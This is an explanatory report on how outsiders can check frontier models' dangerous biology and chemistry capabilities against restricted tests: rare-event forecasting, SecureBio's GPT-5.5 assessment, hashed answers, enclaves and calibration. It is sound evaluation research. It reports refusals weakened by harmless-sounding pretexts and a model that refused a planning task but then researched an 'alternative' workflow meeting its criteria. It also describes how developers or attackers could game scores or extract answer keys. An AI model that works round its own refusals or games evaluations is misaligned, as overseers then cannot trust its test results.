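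Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The most effective of 10,000 queries should then work about once in 460 tries, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 60. An evaluator could therefore predict a serious problem even if no query worked during testing.

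Jones and colleagues tested forecasts from small samples on Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful answer.

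If the behavior is very rare, measuring *p* for one query can take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number 10- to 20-fold. They altered a model to make harmful responses more common, sampled *k* responses from the altered version, and corrected for the change:

estimate = (1/k) Σ (p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)) × h(xᵢ)

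Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models write response xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. If half of 500 responses are harmful and their average ratio p/q is 1/5,000, the original model gives a harmful response about once in 10,000 tries. The method needs the model's weights, so the developer would have to run it for a closed model.

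Small grading errors become serious at these rates. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 requests when they sampled one response per request, but to 74% when they sampled 10,000 per request and counted every request with at least one harmful response. Even if every response were harmless, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests. Some of the 74% may therefore be grading errors.

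The choice of inputs matters just as much. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to evade safeguards, the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries they make forecasts for. An outside evaluator can't assume that synthetic questions and a restricted test share a distribution. Both methods also need a defined behavior and a grader that can recognize it, so they can't find a kind of response that nobody has thought to look for.

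## How can a result on the real items be checked without reading them?

An outside evaluator who can't read the restricted items may still get a result on them. In the simplest arrangement, the custodian runs the items on the model, grades the responses and publishes the scores. The evaluator then needs no substitute test, but has to trust the custodian's questions, prompts and grading.

### A custodian's report on GPT-5.5

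SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a detailed recent example. SecureBio had access to the two checkpoints mentioned earlier, with the biological content filter off, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran four question-and-answer tests on the later checkpoint.

| Test | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% | None |
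| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The model beat every expert who had taken these tests, except one who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. Its virology score was the highest SecureBio had recorded. SecureBio gives that score a margin of 0.3 points, which seems to cover only the variation between repeated runs. A different set of 322 virology questions could easily have moved the score by two or three points.

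GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused over 90%. If a model refuses the most dangerous questions and these are also the hardest, its score on the rest will be too high.

The results were less clear when the model had to use tools. ABLE is a set of nine tasks on designing proteins with specialized AI software, and GPT-5.5 often refused on most of them. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some requests, and it still did so with the filter turned off. On the planning task, the model refused at some point in every run, but it often then researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original one.

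Similarly, on ABC-Bench, the test of practical biology tasks described earlier, GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts at the screening task but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio published one score that counts refusals as zero and another that leaves them out, so neither score includes those partly correct answers. Outsiders know about them only because SecureBio read the transcripts and described what it found.

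Three SecureBio experts also spent about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints. The models usually redirected dangerous questions towards general concepts and withheld practical details, but a harmless-sounding reason for the request sometimes weakened the refusal. SecureBio did not test systematically whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

### Holdouts and rules for evaluators

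A custodian that uses the same items for years also has to check that they haven't leaked. SecureBio says in its published principles for model assessment that it keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the others. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them.

Small holdout sets can detect only large leaks. Suppose a model gets 60% on 200 shared questions and 50% on 50 held-out ones. The difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. The held-out questions might also be harder. SecureBio could check this by testing models released before it shared any questions, because they should show the same gap if the two sets differ in difficulty.

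SecureBio also adds canary strings to its tests. These are unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tasks, and it reports only overall statistics to them so that companies can't train for particular questions. But if SecureBio runs a held-out question through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer's servers receive the text.

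As a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, covering access, conflicts of interest, control over methods, disclosure and sensitive information. To comply with it, SecureBio refuses funding that depends on the results. Developers can read its reports in advance and ask it to remove trade secrets, but they can't remove unfavorable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction affects its conclusions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. These rules should make a biased report less likely, although outsiders mostly have to trust SecureBio to follow them.

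### How much access evaluators get

Even an independent custodian can only test what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read outputs but not examine the model's internals. They usually have days rather than weeks to run their tests. Apollo Research, a specialist testing group, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

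Evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous capability when their access is short and shallow. With more time, they can fix a faulty test, run it again and try better prompts. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, which can make scores less noisy. "White-box" access includes the full internals and the ability to train the model further. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that combine these kinds of access with more information about the model. They note that AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access" but doesn't specify which kind each test needs.

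Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about third-party access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks, including theft of the model and stolen login details. Google supported the work, and developers took part in the workshops behind it, but so did evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and logs of what each evaluator does. Brundage and colleagues point out that access is currently at the developer's discretion.

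### Publishing questions with hashed answers

An outside evaluator could avoid relying on a custodian's test run if the questions were public and only the answers were secret. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way to do this using a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change to the text gives a completely different string, and the text can't practically be calculated from the string. Many websites store passwords as hashes for this last reason.

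The procedure has four steps:

1. Several experts write questions with short answers. They hash each answer together with its question and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they are confident about and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
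4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

The correct answers are published only as hashes, and even the auditor never sees them in readable form. An outside evaluator puts a question to the model, hashes the model's answer together with the question, and compares the result with the published hash. If the two match, the model's answer was correct.

The method works only for questions with one exact answer. If the reference answer to a question about the strawberry recipe is "ethanol", then "ethyl alcohol" and "cold ethanol" count as wrong. Bricman suggests asking for, say, the standard name of a chemical. Requiring an exact answer excludes most tests of troubleshooting or planning, which probably matter more for judging whether a model could help an attacker. The experts' cross-check also removes questions that only one of them can answer, although such rare knowledge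 may be the most worrying kind in a model.

An attacker can hash likely answers until one matches. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses. Bricman recommends obscure answers and a hash function slow enough that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 10,000 chemical names would then take about a week on one core, but ten minutes on 1,000 cores. Because the experts hash each answer with its question, an attacker has to start again for every question.

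Language models make guessing much easier. If the right answer is among a model's 100 most likely guesses, an attacker can find it in under two hours on one core. Bricman replies that a model that ranks the answer that high already has some of the knowledge. That is fair, but the attacker can still use the published hash to find out which of the 100 guesses is correct.

Hashing the answers doesn't help if the question itself is hazardous. A question can reveal that a technique exists or that experts consider it important, and Bricman acknowledges that secrecy about the answer might attract more attention to it. He considers adding many harmless questions as decoys, but this makes the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% without answering any of the dangerous ones correctly.

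### Running the test in a sealed part of a computer

When both the items and the model have to stay secret, the evaluation can run in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The custodian loads the items, the developer loads the model, and the enclave releases only the agreed results.

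Before sending their files, the custodian and the developer use remote attestation to check what software the enclave is running, since a malicious program could copy the files. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that outsiders can trace back to the manufacturer. The custodian and the developer check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect, which they can calculate themselves if the software is public. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, they encrypt their files and send them.

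*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step procedure based on this idea. First, an enclave can compress the developer's model and sign a record that links the compressed version to the original. Next, an enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Finally, customers use the model in an enclave that checks the model's hash against this record and signs every answer. The last step guards against the mismatch described earlier between the tested model and the one customers use.

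The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, the news-summary test XSum, and ToxicChat, which measures toxic responses.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
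| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself hardly affected the scores, but the compressed model scored about six or seven points lower on MMLU than the uncompressed one. The signed record proves that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but not that they would get the same score.

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but their figures imply about 48 times for the enclave. The 21.7 figure matches the run without an enclave. The prototype ran at 1.84 tokens per second, so 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 15 hours.

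Newer graphics processors have enclaves of their own, which removes most of this overhead. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit group, encrypted the prompts and graded the outputs. This test was much more realistic than a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, which used only the old public model GPT-2 and five public biology questions.

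The Gemini pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them. Here, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Google's software also remained proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect everything that handled its prompts. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these gaps and plan to reduce them. They report no scores for the model, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can work but doesn't show what Gemini can do.

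### Choosing whom to trust

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, built a platform that offers five ways to run a private benchmark. Three of them rely on trusting someone:

- The model's owner receives the questions through its usual interface and promises not to train on them.
- The benchmark's owner downloads an open model and runs the test.
- A third party receives both the model and the questions.

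The fourth method is an enclave. The fifth is secure multi-party computation, which, unlike an enclave, needs no special chip. In this method, the custodian's and developer's computers exchange scrambled numbers to calculate the score together, without either side learning the other's secrets.

To compare an enclave with multi-party computation, they used Llama 2 7B and a test with 5,153 text passages. The enclave took 0.054 seconds per passage, about 1% longer than an ordinary third-party run. Multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds per passage, and the full test would have sent about 199,000 gigabytes between the two computers, compared with 26 gigabytes for the enclave. Multi-party computation also assumes that both sides follow the procedure honestly and that the model's architecture is public. The architecture of a frontier model is usually secret, so an enclave looks much more practical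 for testing one.

All five options run a benchmark and report its results, so they may miss an ability that the model hides. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an enclave that would also let evaluators study signals from inside the model. Controls on what leaves the enclave would limit how much of the model an evaluator could extract. The paper describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the part that would provide the internal signals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

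| Arrangement | What the outside evaluator learns | Whom the evaluator must trust | Faults the evaluator could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The custodian runs the test | The score and the custodian's account of its methods | The custodian, and the developer to supply the right model | Weak elicitation, if the custodian describes it |
| Hashed answers | The result on every question | The experts who wrote the answers | Unclear questions; weak elicitation, by trying other prompts |
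| Enclave | The score and a signed record of what produced it | The chip's manufacturer, the cloud provider and whoever checked the software | Weak elicitation or a faulty grader, if the test code is public |
| Multi-party computation | The agreed result | Both sides to follow the procedure | Weak elicitation or a faulty grader, if the test code is public |
| Enclave with internal signals (proposed) | The score and some data from inside the model | The same parties as for an enclave, and the designers of the interface | Possibly hidden abilities as well |

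### A correct run of a bad test

None of these arrangements lets an outsider find a wrong reference answer. If 20 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 80, and an enclave will still sign that score, because the signature proves only that a certain program ran on certain files. To judge whether the test measures a dangerous ability, someone qualified has to read the items and compare them with what an attacker would need to do.

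Rajore and colleagues suggest having an auditor check a random sample of the items. If 5% or more of a large test is bad, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items are all good is at most

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If the auditor finds no faults in 100 items, very probably at least 95% of the test items are good. A dishonest custodian could show the auditor good items and then use others. To prevent this, the custodian first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each item, which fixes the item without revealing it. The auditor then chooses which items to inspect, and an enclave can check that the evaluation uses the same items.

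Having an auditor read a sample of the items works better for large tests than for small ones. Anthropic's private bioweapons set had only 33 questions, so the auditor would have to read all of them. The auditor should also review the elicitation, because checking the items doesn't show whether the evaluator used good prompts or allowed enough attempts.

### Using a few real results for calibration

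A custodian who can't run the full test for every outsider could provide a few real results to correct a cheaper method. Scores for several models would let an evaluator fit the linear correction for a proxy test described earlier, and check it on models left out of the fit. A small number of real grades can also correct a copied grader:

corrected score = copied grader's average on all responses + average of (real grade − copied grade) on the sample

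Suppose the copied grader passes 62% of 1,000 responses, and the custodian regrades a random 100 of them. The copied grader wrongly failed 12 of these and wrongly passed 4, so its score is about 8 points too low, and the corrected score is 70%. The standard error of the correction is about 3.9 points. Using only the custodian's 100 grades would have given a standard error of about 4.6 points, so this copied grader improves precision only slightly. With 5 errors in the sample instead of 16, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points. The correction requires a random sample and may not apply to a new model that gives different kinds of responses.

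Every result on the real items also reveals something about the restricted test. Bricman describes how an attacker could find the answers even if a system reports only the number correct. The attacker changes one answer at a time and watches the score, as with partial credit from a copied grader. On a multiple-choice test with 100 questions and four options each, an attacker who knows the questions can work out the whole answer key in at most 201 submissions.

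A developer who can't see the questions could still learn what they cover. It could train one version of a model on growing cells and another on purification, submit both, and see which training raised the score more. This would work even if the custodian reported only overall scores. A custodian can limit the number of submissions and round the scores. It can also use a different random sample of items each time, so that small changes in the score are hard to distinguish from chance. But these measures make calibration harder, because correcting a proxy test requires precise scores from many models.
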